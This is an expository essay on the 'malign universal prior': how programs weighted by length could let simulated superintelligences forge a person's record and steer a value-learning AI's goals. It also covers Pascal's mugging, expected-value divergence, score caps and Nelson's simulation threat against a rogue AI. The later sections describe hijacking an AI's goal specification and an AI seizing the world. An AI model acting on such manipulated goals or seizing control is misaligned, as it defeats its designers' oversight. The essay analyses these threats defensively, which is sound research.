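# Adversarial copies in the universal prior: keeping low-weight and hostile programs from deciding an expected value

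## What does it mean to weight a decision by a universal prior?

A universal prior gives every computer program a weight of 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 as an idealised method of prediction, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Some later proposals for giving an artificial intelligence its goals use a sum over all programs, weighted in this way, and read the goal from a particular person, or a record of that person, which the program contains. But some programs describe whole universes, which may have inhabitants. An inhabitant with its own aims would have a motive to produce imitations of the person or the record (adversarial copies) to pull the sum towards those aims. How far this could work depends on how much weight the copies hold.

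### Programs and their weights

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine once it has a description of that machine on its tape. An ordinary computer running software is similar, except that its memory is limited. Each machine's description is a string of bits, so every procedure a computer can follow has a length once we choose a universal machine to run it, called the reference machine.

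Length then measures complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of "one thousand 9s in a row", which specifies a thousand-digit number in about twenty-five characters, whereas a random number of the same size has no complete description much shorter than itself. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Program lengths can work as weights only if no program is the beginning of another. The reference machine reads its program from a tape that moves in only one direction, so the bits themselves have to mark where the program ends. If 010 is a complete program, then 0101 and 01011 cannot be programs. A set of strings with this property is called prefix-free.

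Now suppose the machine's input comes from a fair coin, one flip per bit. The chance that the flips begin with a given program of L bits is 2^-L, which is exactly its weight. Two different programs can never both stand at the start of the same sequence of flips, because one would then be the opening of the other. So the chances exclude one another and cannot add up to more than one:

Σ 2^-L(p) ≤ 1

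This is the Kraft inequality. For example, the four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. Without the prefix-free condition, the total would be infinite if every string counted, because the two one-bit strings have a total weight of one, as do the four two-bit strings, and so on for every length. With the condition, the total can still be less than one, because some sequences of coin flips never form a working program.

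The usual defence of this weighting combines two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, so every program gets some weight. Occam's razor favours simpler theories, so shorter programs get more. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that Occam's razor adds much to this defence. The proofs that the method learns to predict well require it to give some weight to every candidate in a very broad class, and they hold whether or not the weights are described in terms of simplicity.

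### Learning from data

Data enter by elimination. Take a string of observed bits, discard every program whose output conflicts with it, and rescale the weights of the survivors so that they add up to one. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then a ratio: the weight of the programs that print the observed string followed by a 1, divided by the weight of all the programs that print the observed string. (No algorithm can carry this out exactly.)

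Eliminating programs that contradict the data doesn't change the ratio between the weights of any two that remain. If two programs print the same million bits and differ on the next one, observing those million bits doesn't favor either program, and their relative weight is still determined by their lengths.

This does limited harm in pure prediction. If the true source of the data is a deterministic program of K bits, the probabilities that the method assigns to wrong next bits add up, over all time, to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of the program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693. The bound does not determine when the errors occur or how serious their consequences are.

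### From prediction to decision

To choose an action, one needs a score as well as a weight. Let S(p, a) be the score that program p assigns to action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected value of the action, up to a common factor, is

V(a) = Σ 2^-L(p) × S(p, a)

where the sum runs over all programs that fit the data. Dividing by the total weight of those programs turns V(a) into a proper average. The divisor is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which action comes out on top.

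Suppose that only three programs fit the data and that the AI has to choose between actions A and B.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share after rescaling | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Q | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| R | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Action A gets (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.70. Action B gets (8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0) / 11 ≈ 0.53. The AI picks A, although two of the three programs score B higher. P is only two bits shorter than Q and three bits shorter than R, but that gives it almost three quarters of the weight.

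One more observation can overturn this. If the next bit of data contradicts P, the shares of Q and R rise to 2/3 and 1/3, the value of A drops to about 0.17, and B becomes the better choice, with a value of about 0.87.

### The reference machine and its constant

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if a suitable fixed string, which acts as an interpreter, comes before the program. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) includes this property in its definition of universality. By the invariance theorem, if the interpreter takes c bits, anything the imitated machine can express in L bits takes at most L + c bits on the imitating one. Because c depends on the pair of machines and not on the length of the string being expressed, textbooks often treat the choice of machine as harmless.

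The constant may well be negligible for a string of a billion bits. But a constant of c bits changes a program's weight by a factor of 2^c, so it can put either of two hypotheses ahead when their lengths differ by only a few bits. In the toy case, take a second reference machine on which P needs five bits, two more than before, while Q and R keep their lengths. The weights of P, Q and R are now in the ratio 2 to 2 to 1, A gets 0.46 and B gets 0.68, so the decision flips.

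Real constants can be far larger than that. Conway's Game of Life is a simple set of rules for cells that switch on and off on a grid, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists programs for it of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The gap between the shortest and the longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits. People who compete to write very short programs use languages with many built-in features, so this pair may exaggerate the difference between sensible reference machines, but it does show how much of a program's complexity can be built into the language.

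Requiring a natural machine does not settle which machine to use. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes calling a machine natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some machine that everyone already accepts. But the treatise concedes that there is no such agreed machine, and that looking for the most natural one to fill the role is circular. Sterkenburg writes that the theorem allows the difference between a string's complexities on two machines to "be literally anything" if the machines are chosen after the string.

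A bad choice of machine adds only a fixed number of errors to prediction, but decisions have no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that picks its actions by expected reward under a universal prior. The proof takes any computable policy, however foolish, and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. This environment then receives nearly all the weight in the prior. If the ordinary mixture keeps about 1% of the weight, departing has an expected value of at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent follows the policy whenever doing so has a higher expected value. Since it never departs, it never gathers evidence against the punishing environment,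 whose weight therefore never falls. The resulting prior still meets the definition of a universal prior.

Leike and Hutter built this prior to make a point about optimality proofs, and nobody would choose it by accident. But the mechanism is of wider interest, because a hypothesis that reproduces all the evidence so far loses no weight, whatever it implies about untried actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and mentions a partial remedy, making the agent explore. Exploration would be of little use to an AI that fixes its goals once, from a single sum.

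### Finding a person without knowing the physics

In a value-learning scheme, which sets an AI's goals by reference to human judgement or behaviour instead of listing them, the scores come from an intended observer, meaning the person, record or agent whose judgement or data the designers mean to use. The designers cannot write out that person's values, or give the AI a complete physical description of the world with the person's location marked. They can supply data, such as everything the person typed over a month.

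The universal prior offers a way to get from the data to the person. Every program that prints the month's typing is a hypothesis about where the typing came from, and the designers need not know in advance which hypothesis is right. If a program contains the person, the scheme can use what that person would conclude about an action, perhaps after long reflection, as S(p, a). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is an early precise proposal of this general kind. It tries to specify a goal formally, though Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said he did not consider the result an adequate solution to the control problem. *PreDCA*, an alignment protocol by Vanessa Kosoy, also uses simplicity weights, applying them to the utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes) that an agent might have.

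A short program that outputs a month of someone's typing could simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then read off what the person types. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that the program simulating the whole universe may be the shortest of these, because the universe's starting conditions are simpler than those of the Earth on any given day. The prior gives longer programs less weight regardless of how long they take to run, so simulating billions of years of history does not reduce a program's weight.

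A program of this sort has two parts. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the split its formal shape: one program, q, generates a universe, and a second program, s, takes that universe as input and extracts what a particular observer records. The second part is the pointer. A complete hypothesis is the pair, and its length is the sum

Length(q) + Length(s)

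so its weight is the weight of the universe multiplied by the weight of the pointer.

Leaving the pointer out would make the comparison meaningless. Hutter's example is a program that counts in binary and writes the numbers end to end: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The program is very short, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe. It is worthless as a theory because the pointer to that recording takes about as many bits as the recording itself. A program that computes a lawful universe is longer, but it needs a much shorter pointer.

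Hutter also roughly estimates the length of the pointer to one human being. He estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes as a naively written program, and perhaps a tenth of that, or around 16,000 bits, at its shortest. On these figures the pointer makes up less than one per cent of the hypothesis.

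The figure of 111 bits is probably too low for a value-learning scheme. Indexing stars or people requires defining what counts as a star or a person, and those definitions also take bits. The index only locates the person, so the program must then find the keystrokes and put them into the right format. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* says this step is likely to be very complicated. However many bits are needed in total, every hypothesis that contains the real typist has to include them in some form.

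Other programs may produce the same record because they contain a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, reproduce the typing bit for bit, and then continue it to serve their own ends. Such a program fits the data as well as one that contains the real typist. If these programs have enough weight, or give extreme enough scores, they will determine which action has the highest expected value.

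## When do low-weight programs dominate the expected value?

A program's contribution to the expected value is its weight multiplied by its score, so a program with very little weight can matter if it returns an enormous score or if it belongs to a very large group of programs whose small contributions add up. Capping the scores addresses only the first case.

### One program with an enormous stake

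Suppose the program that contains the intended observer scores action A one point above action B. Another program fits the evidence equally well but is 100 bits longer, so it has 2^-100 times the weight of the first. It scores B above A by 2^120 points. Its contribution to the expected difference between the actions is 2^-100 × 2^120 = 2^20, or about a million, times that of the intended program, so the AI picks B.

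The extra 100 bits are more than enough to specify such a stake, because a program can compute 2^120 instead of storing its digits. A slightly longer program can define a much larger number, such as 3↑↑↑3. In Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its weight shrinks, because the universal prior ignores running time.

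His example is a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Most people would walk away. An agent that maximises expected value has to multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths by the probability that the story is true, and that probability is not nearly small enough to offset the number of deaths. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller figures. Pascal puts the probability that the stranger will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The stranger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, so the net expected gain is 99 happy days, and Pascal pays.

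Bostrom's figures may be too small to cause the problem. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, says he would give the stranger less than one chance in 10^18. An offer to save 10^100 lives carries little expected value if the story behind it takes more than 332 bits to specify, because 2^-332 is about 10^-100. But for an offer of 10^(10^100) lives, the story would have to take about 3 × 10^100 bits to keep the expected value low, and writing down the bigger number adds only a few symbols to the program.

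The stranger could also be someone who kills people only if he gets the money. Yudkowsky argues that no mathematical rule makes this possibility exactly cancel the opposite one. With stakes this large, any remaining difference would settle the decision.

### De Blanc's theorems

With unbounded stakes, the expected value may not exist. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved this for a simple agent whose environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs, knows the outputs, and is considering a new input.

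The theorem shows that the expected utility of the new input does not converge if three conditions hold. First, the agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the known outputs. Second, each of these functions has a probability of at least some positive amount computable from its program. The universal prior meets this condition because it gives a function with an L-bit program a probability of at least 2^-L. Third, the agent's utility depends on the output, and the absolute value of that utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

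The proof compares two rates of growth. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints on the new input, ignoring programs that never halt. B is related to the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a halting program of a given size can run. Like that function, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

De Blanc then turns each program n into a hypothesis. On inputs already tried, the hypothesis returns the known outputs. On the new input, it runs program n and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number n prints. An algorithm can carry out this conversion, so 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability is at most some computable function of n. B exceeds that function infinitely often, and each time it does, one of the hypotheses contributes at least 1 to the sum in absolute value. A series with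 infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and has a utility function over its endless sequence of perceptions. Suppose that, for any level of utility, some finite run of perceptions guarantees at least that much, and that an algorithm can confirm the guarantee. Then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent therefore cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. More data would not help, because the hypotheses in the proof reproduce everything the agent has seen.

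De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption of the 2009 theorem was that utility depends only on perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing their family but not about the family itself. A value-learning scheme reads its score from a person inside the program, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But the same construction works against any scheme that accepts whatever number a program returns. For each program n, there is a longer one that prints the month of typing and then returns the number n prints as the score of some action. If n has L bits and the additions take a fixed c bits, the longer program has a weight of 2^-(L + c). For large enough L, some L-bit program prints a number greater than 2^(L + c), so infinitely many terms in the expected value exceed 1, even without an adversary.

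### Capping the score or penalising large stakes

De Blanc lists several ways to keep the expected value finite. One could use a smaller set of hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions equals its Kolmogorov complexity, the utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite. He suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. Yudkowsky notes that prediction already has this kind of bound, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1 or below 0.

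The main alternative is to lower the probabilities rather than the stakes. The economist Robin Hanson argued that few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If at most a handful of people among N can each decide what happens to all N, your chance of being one of them is at most on the order of 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It divides the probability of a claim to affect N people by N, which cancels the factor of N in the stakes.

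The penalty stops the mugger, but it can also make true claims impossible to believe. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers, and the listener still refuses to pay because the claim's prior probability was one in 10^(10^100). Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could shift the odds by at most a factor of 10^(10^26). A physicist with this prior would also have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the data if it implied that our descendants could create 10^(10^100) people. Smaller stakes don't cause this problem. If about 10^11 humans are responsible for a future of 10^80 centuries of life, the penalty is about 10^-68, and 226 bits of evidence can overcome it.

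Yudkowsky also considers a listener who updates on the hole in the sky and then pays. If the evidence favours the stranger's story by a billion to one, the expected benefit rises to about a billion lives for five dollars, however many lives the stranger promised. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than refusing, but he is uneasy about someone paying while assigning the promise a probability of about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. He called the proposal his best current idea and described the problem as "wide-open". A later forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends a prior that penalises large utilities as the most promising justification for refusing the mugger, but concedes that such a prior may still justify some long shots.

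A leverage penalty doesn't make the sum converge without help from the simplicity weights. If the probability of saving N lives were exactly 1/N for every N, each N would add one expected life and the total would be infinite. With both penalties, an L-bit program that describes a stake of N contributes roughly

2^-L × (1/N) × N = 2^-L

and by the Kraft inequality these contributions add up to at most one.

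This is also roughly what a program contributes when its score is capped at 1. A cap and a leverage penalty therefore affect the sum in much the same way, but they affect belief differently. With a cap, the AI can still accept the dark energy theory, and the designers don't have to count the people in every hypothetical universe. A value-learning scheme can enforce a cap by treating any score above 1 as 1 and any score below 0 as 0.

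A drawback of the cap is that it can make the differences between ordinary policies very small. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a scheme in which the AI asks a simulated person to explore a possible future and rate it between 0 and 1. A person who thinks one future is a million times better than another has to fit both onto that scale. If a rating of 1 stands for the best future imaginable, two ordinary policies may differ by only a millionth.

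### Many programs with small contributions

With scores between 0 and 1, a single program 100 bits longer than the intended one can change the comparison by at most 2^-100 of the intended program's weight, which is too little to matter in practice. But 2^100 programs of that length together have as much weight as the intended program, and if they agree on a score, they affect the expected value as much as it does.

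Large groups like this are easy to produce. Any working program of L bits can be changed to read 100 further bits and ignore them. Those bits can be filled in 2^100 ways, giving 2^100 longer programs with the same total weight as the original, apart from the few bits needed to make the change. The extra bits could also do something, such as vary the history of a simulated universe. The length of each program is therefore a poor guide to the weight of the group.

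The total weight of very long programs may not be negligible either. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that, for the kind of prefix-free machine that defines the universal prior, the fraction of N-bit strings that are halting programs tends to zero as N grows. Each of these programs has a weight of 2^-N, so the fraction equals their total weight. The total weight at each length therefore also tends to zero, but extremely slowly.

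Programs with negligible individual weights can have a large total weight if most of their bits are filler. Suppose 60 bits are enough to define the number 10^100 and instruct the machine to keep reading filler until the whole program is that long. Each program that begins with those 60 bits is 10^100 bits long and has negligible weight, but together they have a weight of 2^-60, which is 2^940 times the weight of a single 1,000-bit program. The same construction works for any length that has a short description, however large the length is.

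Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, analyse how slowly this kind of total shrinks. They give each natural number a weight according to how simple it is to describe, and ask how large a cut-off must be for all the numbers beyond it to weigh less than 2^-m in total. The filler argument lets us read their numbers as program lengths, up to a constant factor in the weights. Their results imply that the cut-off is at least as large as the longest running time of any halting program of about m bits. No computable function of m gives an upper bound on that running time. If one did, we could run every m-bit program for that long and find out which ones ever halt, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general.

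*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) compares the universal prior with any series of non-negative terms that an algorithm can generate and that has a finite sum. The remainder of such a series after N terms is at most a constant times the prior's remainder. For instance, the series with terms 1/(n (log n)^2) has a remainder of about 1/log N, which only halves when N is squared. The prior's remainder is always at least some fixed fraction of this series' remainder.

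Designers therefore cannot check every program up to some length and then use an algorithm to bound the weight of the rest as tightly as they like. They could exclude long programs by changing the prior, but that has its own drawbacks. A heavy tail is not evidence of hostile programs, however. Much of the tail consists of short programs padded with filler, and many of those don't fit the data. The intended program has padded versions too, so padding doesn't obviously favour either the hostile programs or the intended one.

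*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) explains a standard theorem that the total weight of all the programs that print a given string and then halt equals the weight of the shortest such program, up to a constant factor. So if 2^100 programs of L + 100 bits all print the month's typing, some single program of about L bits must print it too. And if the intended program is the shortest one that prints the record, all its rivals together have at most a constant times its weight.

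Nothing guarantees that the constant is small. If it is ten bits, rivals could have a thousand times the intended weight without violating the theorem.

### The dominance condition

Once scores have a cap, we can work out how much hostile weight a decision can tolerate. Let W be the total weight of the programs that contain the intended observers, and let m be the average margin by which those observers prefer action a to action b, weighting each program as usual. Let H be the total weight of the adversaries' programs, and let d be the most by which any of them can score b above a. For now, assume that no other program affects the comparison. Then

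V(a) − V(b) ≥ W × m − H × d

so action a is certain to beat b if W × m > H × d. This is the dominance condition. With scores between 0 and 1, d is at most 1, which an adversary achieves by giving b a score of 1 and a a score of 0.

For a margin of 0.1, the adversaries must have less than a tenth of the intended observers' weight. The intended observers therefore need a lead of more than about 3.3 bits (log2(10)).

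| Margin between a and b | Adversaries' weight must stay below | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% of the intended weight | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 19.9 bits |

Programs P, Q and R from the toy example illustrate the rule. Suppose P contains the intended observer. It has 8 of the 11 parts of weight and scores A 0.5 higher than B, so it adds 4 to A's side. Q and R have the other 3 parts and can subtract at most 3, so A wins whatever scores they return. On the second reference machine, the weights of P, Q and R are 2, 2 and 1. P then adds only 1, while Q and R could subtract 3, so B can win. With the scores in the example, it does.

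How much weight the adversaries need depends on the margin between the observers' ratings of their own choice and of the action the adversaries want. If the observers would rate the adversaries' action at 0 and the best available action at 0.9, the adversaries need at least 90% of the intended observers' weight to win. They need much less if they can find an action that the observers rate almost as highly as the best one. A scale that leaves room for unimaginably good futures also helps them, because it makes the differences between ordinary actions smaller. At a margin of one millionth, the intended observers need a lead of about 20 bits.

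The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because adversaries may want different things. For example, a program whose designers want some action c may give both a and b a score of 0, in which case it doesn't affect the choice between them. H should also include any program that is neither intended nor hostile, unless we know something about its scores, because a program that returns arbitrary numbers can do as much damage as a hostile one.

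Without a cap on scores (or a substitute such as a leverage penalty), d has no limit, and a single program with almost no weight can violate the condition. With a cap, only the ratio of H to W matters, and the cap doesn't change that ratio. In the example of 2^100 programs, each 100 bits longer than the intended one, H equals W. Against a margin of 0.1, the adversaries need only a tenth of that weight, so 2^97 of those programs would be enough. Whether adversaries could obtain so much weight depends on how few bits a program needs to describe a universe that contains them and the data they imitate.

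Hibbard's scheme uses only the most probable program instead of summing over all of them, so longer programs have no influence, whatever their total weight. But if a hostile program fits the data as well as the intended program and is one bit shorter, it alone determines the expected value, whereas in a sum it would have two thirds of the two programs' combined weight.

### Programs that never return a score

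Some programs fit all the data and then either stop or run forever without producing anything more, so they never output a verdict on the action. The designers cannot remove all of these programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify every one.

The same gap appears in AIXI's predictions, where the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. The missing probability is commonly interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and propose that it may be just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. An agent can decide under such ignorance by assuming the worst. It considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and uses the lowest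 resulting expected utility, which is called the Choquet integral.

The interpretation of an interaction's end can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each use carries a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^-t. If the end of the interaction is death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value, because the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. That adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, which makes action 2 the better choice.

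Wyeth and Hutter allow many kinds of utility function but require them to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can collect a reward of 1 − 1/t once, at a time t of its choosing, so it always does better by waiting one more step. Their setting has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, which makes every continuous utility function bounded, so de Blanc's divergence cannot occur.

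For a value-learning scheme with scores from 0 to 1, assuming the worst means counting a missing verdict as 0. If a program returns no verdict on either action, it has no effect on the comparison. If it evaluates b but never finishes evaluating a, it can shift the result towards b by as much as 1, as a hostile program can. This could happen even when the program contains the intended observer, if that person never finishes reflecting on a. So such a program's weight belongs with H in the dominance condition.

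Wyeth and Hutter mention another option, normalisation, in which the agent ignores hypotheses that make no prediction and rescales the rest. This could be dangerous if a value-learning scheme applies it separately to each action. Suppose the intended observers have 99% of the weight and score action a at 0.9, but never reach a verdict on action b. Adversaries have the other 1% and score a at 0 and b at 1. If a missing verdict counts as 0, a gets about 0.89 and b gets 0.01. With normalisation, only the adversaries' programs count towards b, so b gets 1 and ranks above a.

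## How could a superintelligence fill the prior with copies that favour it?

A universal prior can contain a hostile program that nobody wrote. Intelligent life may eventually appear in a universe simulated by a short program that only applies simple physical laws to a simple starting state. The inhabitants may realise that people or machines elsewhere use universal priors to make decisions, and they could then forge the data that one of those decision-makers has seen. Christiano argued in 2016 that programs of this kind may hold much of the prior's predictive weight. This malign prior argument grew out of a proposal for controlling a dangerous AI.

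### A threat to a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed that people could influence a rogue AI they had no power over by making it doubt whether its surroundings were real. People would promise in advance that if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate the rogue one, reward the copy for sparing humanity and shut it down otherwise. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise could not be sure that it wasn't the copy.

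Nelson's *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007) describes a case in which the odds depend on program lengths. Alice knows how to build a friendly AI. Bob would mistakenly build a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time. A coin toss decides which of them builds their AI. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will construct Bob's AIXI anyway and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. AIXI therefore starts up with the same inputs either way. If it seizes the world for itself, it earns a reward of 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won, because Alice's AI shuts down a copy that misbehaves. If it seizes power but leaves people reasonably free, it earns 0.999 in both cases.

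AIXI does better by leaving people free if it assigns a probability of more than one in a thousand to Alice having won. So the program that describes her victory can be almost 10 bits longer than the one that describes Bob's (log2(999) ≈ 9.96) and still determine what AIXI does. Nelson describes the two programs as very similar. They have the same physics and the same history up to the toss, and differ mainly in the rule for finding AIXI's inputs. One might look for the first powerful AI built, and the other for the second.

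Nelson thought the plan had only a small chance of working. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the possibility of a simulation, or its designers might have given it an axiom that its world is real. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he cited a forerunner in philosophy, Elga's 2004 argument that a rational Dr Evil should surrender if he might be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture for refusing. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

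Nelson's calculation is the same whether or not the simulator is friendly, so a superintelligence with worse aims than Alice's could make the same threat to an AI that people had designed with great care.

### From a deterrent to a hazard

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses a risk in defining a person mathematically by finding the simplest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. An agent with far greater resources might be simulating that person, and could alter the person's surroundings to change the behaviour that the definition picks out. Agents who use timeless decision theory might even do this on purpose. Under that theory, an agent chooses as though it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's models of it.

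Yudkowsky described a general form of the attack in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, and at first proposed to call it "Christiano's hack". Christiano declined because he thought the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it, and that having his name on it would probably hurt him. Another comment under the page credited Nelson with first suggesting the use of simulations to manipulate an AI's most likely environment.

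Christiano's 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, moved the adversaries into universes that need not be related to ours. Mark Xu restated the argument in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, with a worked example and replies to objections. The argument has never won general acceptance. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist opened *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* by admitting that it had never made sense to them. Cole Wyeth, another sceptic, was partly persuaded and explained why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

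### How the agents would forge a record

Suppose that at the end of the month of typing, the designers ask the typist whether their AI should take action a or action b, and use the universal prior to predict the reply. Every program that fits everything typed that month then prints an answer.

One such program might simulate a universe quite unlike ours. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could run universes rich enough for life, and Xu uses Conway's Game of Life as an example. Inhabitants evolve within the simulation, and those that try to expand their influence eventually control most of the universe. Christiano calls them consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences and act on them. They may take an extremely long time to appear, but running time doesn't reduce a program's weight. They also add nothing to the program's length, because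 they evolve and don't have to be written into it.

Over millions or billions of years, the agents work out the laws and starting state of their universe and compare formal languages for describing them. The description may be long in most languages and very short in one or two. Christiano imagines that our own descendants simulate enough other civilisations to know that perhaps one in a million measures simplicity by Turing machines. They then discover that a Turing machine with 22 states can describe our physics. They could conclude that their behaviour carries a good deal of weight in those civilisations' universal priors, although the discovery would not prove that anyone was running their universe.

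A program that simulates a universe also needs an output channel to print anything, meaning a rule for turning some feature of the universe into bits. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Agents in the simulated universe could control what the program prints by moving the iron. This rule takes many bits to state, so the program has very little weight, and agents would look for simpler rules. In the Game of Life they might choose a region close to the cells that were alive at the start, because those cells are easier to specify than most others. They could write the same message in several places and formats, and the regions they needed might make up a very small part of their universe.

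But the agents never see what the program prints. The output has no effect inside their universe, so they could not find out by experiment which channel is in use, or whether a given pattern counts as a 0 or a 1. Their efforts might therefore seem as likely to push a prediction one way as the other.

Christiano replies that a wrong guess about the channel usually has no effect. Suppose the agents send the month's typing as a stream of photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0, and then send the answer they want. A program that reads the two frequencies the other way round gets every bit wrong, so the designers' data rule it out long before the answer arrives. Only programs that read the stream as the agents intended remain. This answers the worry about symmetry, but the weight of the remaining programs still depends on whether a channel the agents can control is simpler to describe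 than a real keyboard.

Simple channels may be hard to control. If a program reads a cell from the first moment of the universe, it will have printed a long string before life appears. Xu points out that the program containing the real typist has the same difficulty, because it can't start reading at the beginning of time either. A program could start reading at a much later time, since some very large numbers take few bits to specify, or it could wait for a pattern that would never arise naturally and start there. Other channels, such as a cell that the program reads at every tick, may change too fast for any machine to control. The agents can compute in advance and broadcast the results later, but if their physics still prevents them from controlling the channel, they have to use a more complicated one, which reduces their weight in the prior.

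The agents must also work out what to write. They simulate other universes and look for civilisations that base decisions on a universal prior, noting what is at stake and what data the decision-makers have. They gain the most influence by concentrating on priors in which their own universe has an especially short description, and on decisions that matter. If only one decision in a thousand is important, as Xu supposes, agents who ignore the other 999 can give the data for each important decision a thousand times the weight it would get if they covered every decision evenly, a gain of about 10 bits. A value-learning scheme would be a high-priority target. Xu, following Christiano, considers a desperate humanity that uses the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Xu expects that function to represent the values of some simulated universe.

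Once the agents have found the month's typing, they output an exact copy of it, followed by "b". Their program now fits the designers' data as well as the program that contains the real typist, so only their lengths distinguish the two programs. Collecting a second month of typing wouldn't help, because the agents can copy that too. Looking inside the program might not help either, because the agents may have to simulate the typist in full to get every keystroke right. Their program would then contain a person with the same memories who has typed the same words, up to the moment the agents interfere.

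A program that copies a record faithfully and then switches to something else need not be longer than one that only copies, because the switch isn't written into the program. The program specifies only some physics and a channel, and the agents that arise from that physics decide to depart from the record. In the same way, a program for our own universe would produce art forgers without containing any code for forgery.

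If the agents are influencing a long series of predictions, they can write a false bit only once, because their program loses all its weight as soon as the true bit arrives. So they would have to stay accurate until a decision came along that was worth the loss, and Christiano suspects that some would go on predicting accurately forever. A scheme that fixes an AI's goals permanently would be an ideal opportunity to write a false bit, because the goals depend on a single answer, and if the AI acts on it immediately, no later data can discredit the program in time.

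### What the agents would gain

Arbital describes a superintelligence that simulates many AIs like ours to gain control of our AI's future light cone, which is everything the AI could ever affect. The possible gain is very large, and simulating an AI at such an early stage would use almost none of a mature superintelligence's computing power.

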